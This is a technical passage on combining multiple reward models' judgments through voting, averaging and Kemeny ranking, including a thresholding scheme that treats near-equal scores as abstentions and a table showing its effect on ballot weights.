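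Voting also limits the damage when one reward model greatly overrates a response. This matters during training, because the language model may learn to produce more responses of that kind. But voting ignores how strong a preference is, and with three or more responses it can produce cycles, whereas averaging always gives a ranking. Neither method helps much against errors that the reward models share.

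When judges return rankings without scores, voting is the natural choice for combining them. *LLMs Judge Themselves*, a 2025 paper on language models that evaluate each other, favored the Kemeny rule for this.

Benchmark accuracy is a natural basis for weighting reward models, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest caution when the reward models will be used for training. The reward model that is most accurate on a fixed set of pairs may not be the one whose scores train the best language model.

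### Treating near-equal scores as abstentions

A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so its ballot will usually be complete even where the score differences are little more than noise. One remedy is to report a comparison only when the scores differ by more than a threshold t. For a Bradley–Terry model, t = 0.2 omits pairs where the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is less than about 55%.

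The result is always a valid ballot. If x leads y by more than t and y leads z by more than t, then x leads z by more than 2t, so no cycle can occur. An analyst shouldn't record the missing comparisons as ties, because ties must be transitive, but differences of at most t can add up to more than t.

Abstentions reduce the ballot size, which affects the weights. The following example uses four responses and t = 0.3:

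| Scores for a, b, c, d | Comparisons reported | Weight of each under 1/size |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | All 6 | 1/6 |
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.0, 0.9 | 4 (a and b each over c and d) | 1/4 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.25, 0.1 | 1 (a over d) | 1 |

Under 1/size, the third model, which barely distinguishes the responses, gets six times as much weight for its one comparison as the first model gets for each of its six. This seems backward if the scores reflect confidence. If the third model just uses a smaller scale, the threshold has removed most of a good ranking. Constant weights avoid the sixfold increase but don't restore the lost comparisons, so each model needs a threshold that suits its scale.

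Leaving out weak preferences can also reverse a majority, as it can when human raters skip close pairs. That may be the right result if small differences are mostly noise, but if weak preferences are usually correct, the threshold discards useful votes. The developer can check how often each model is right on close pairs with known answers. If a model is right about half the time, leaving out its votes on those pairs loses almost nothing.
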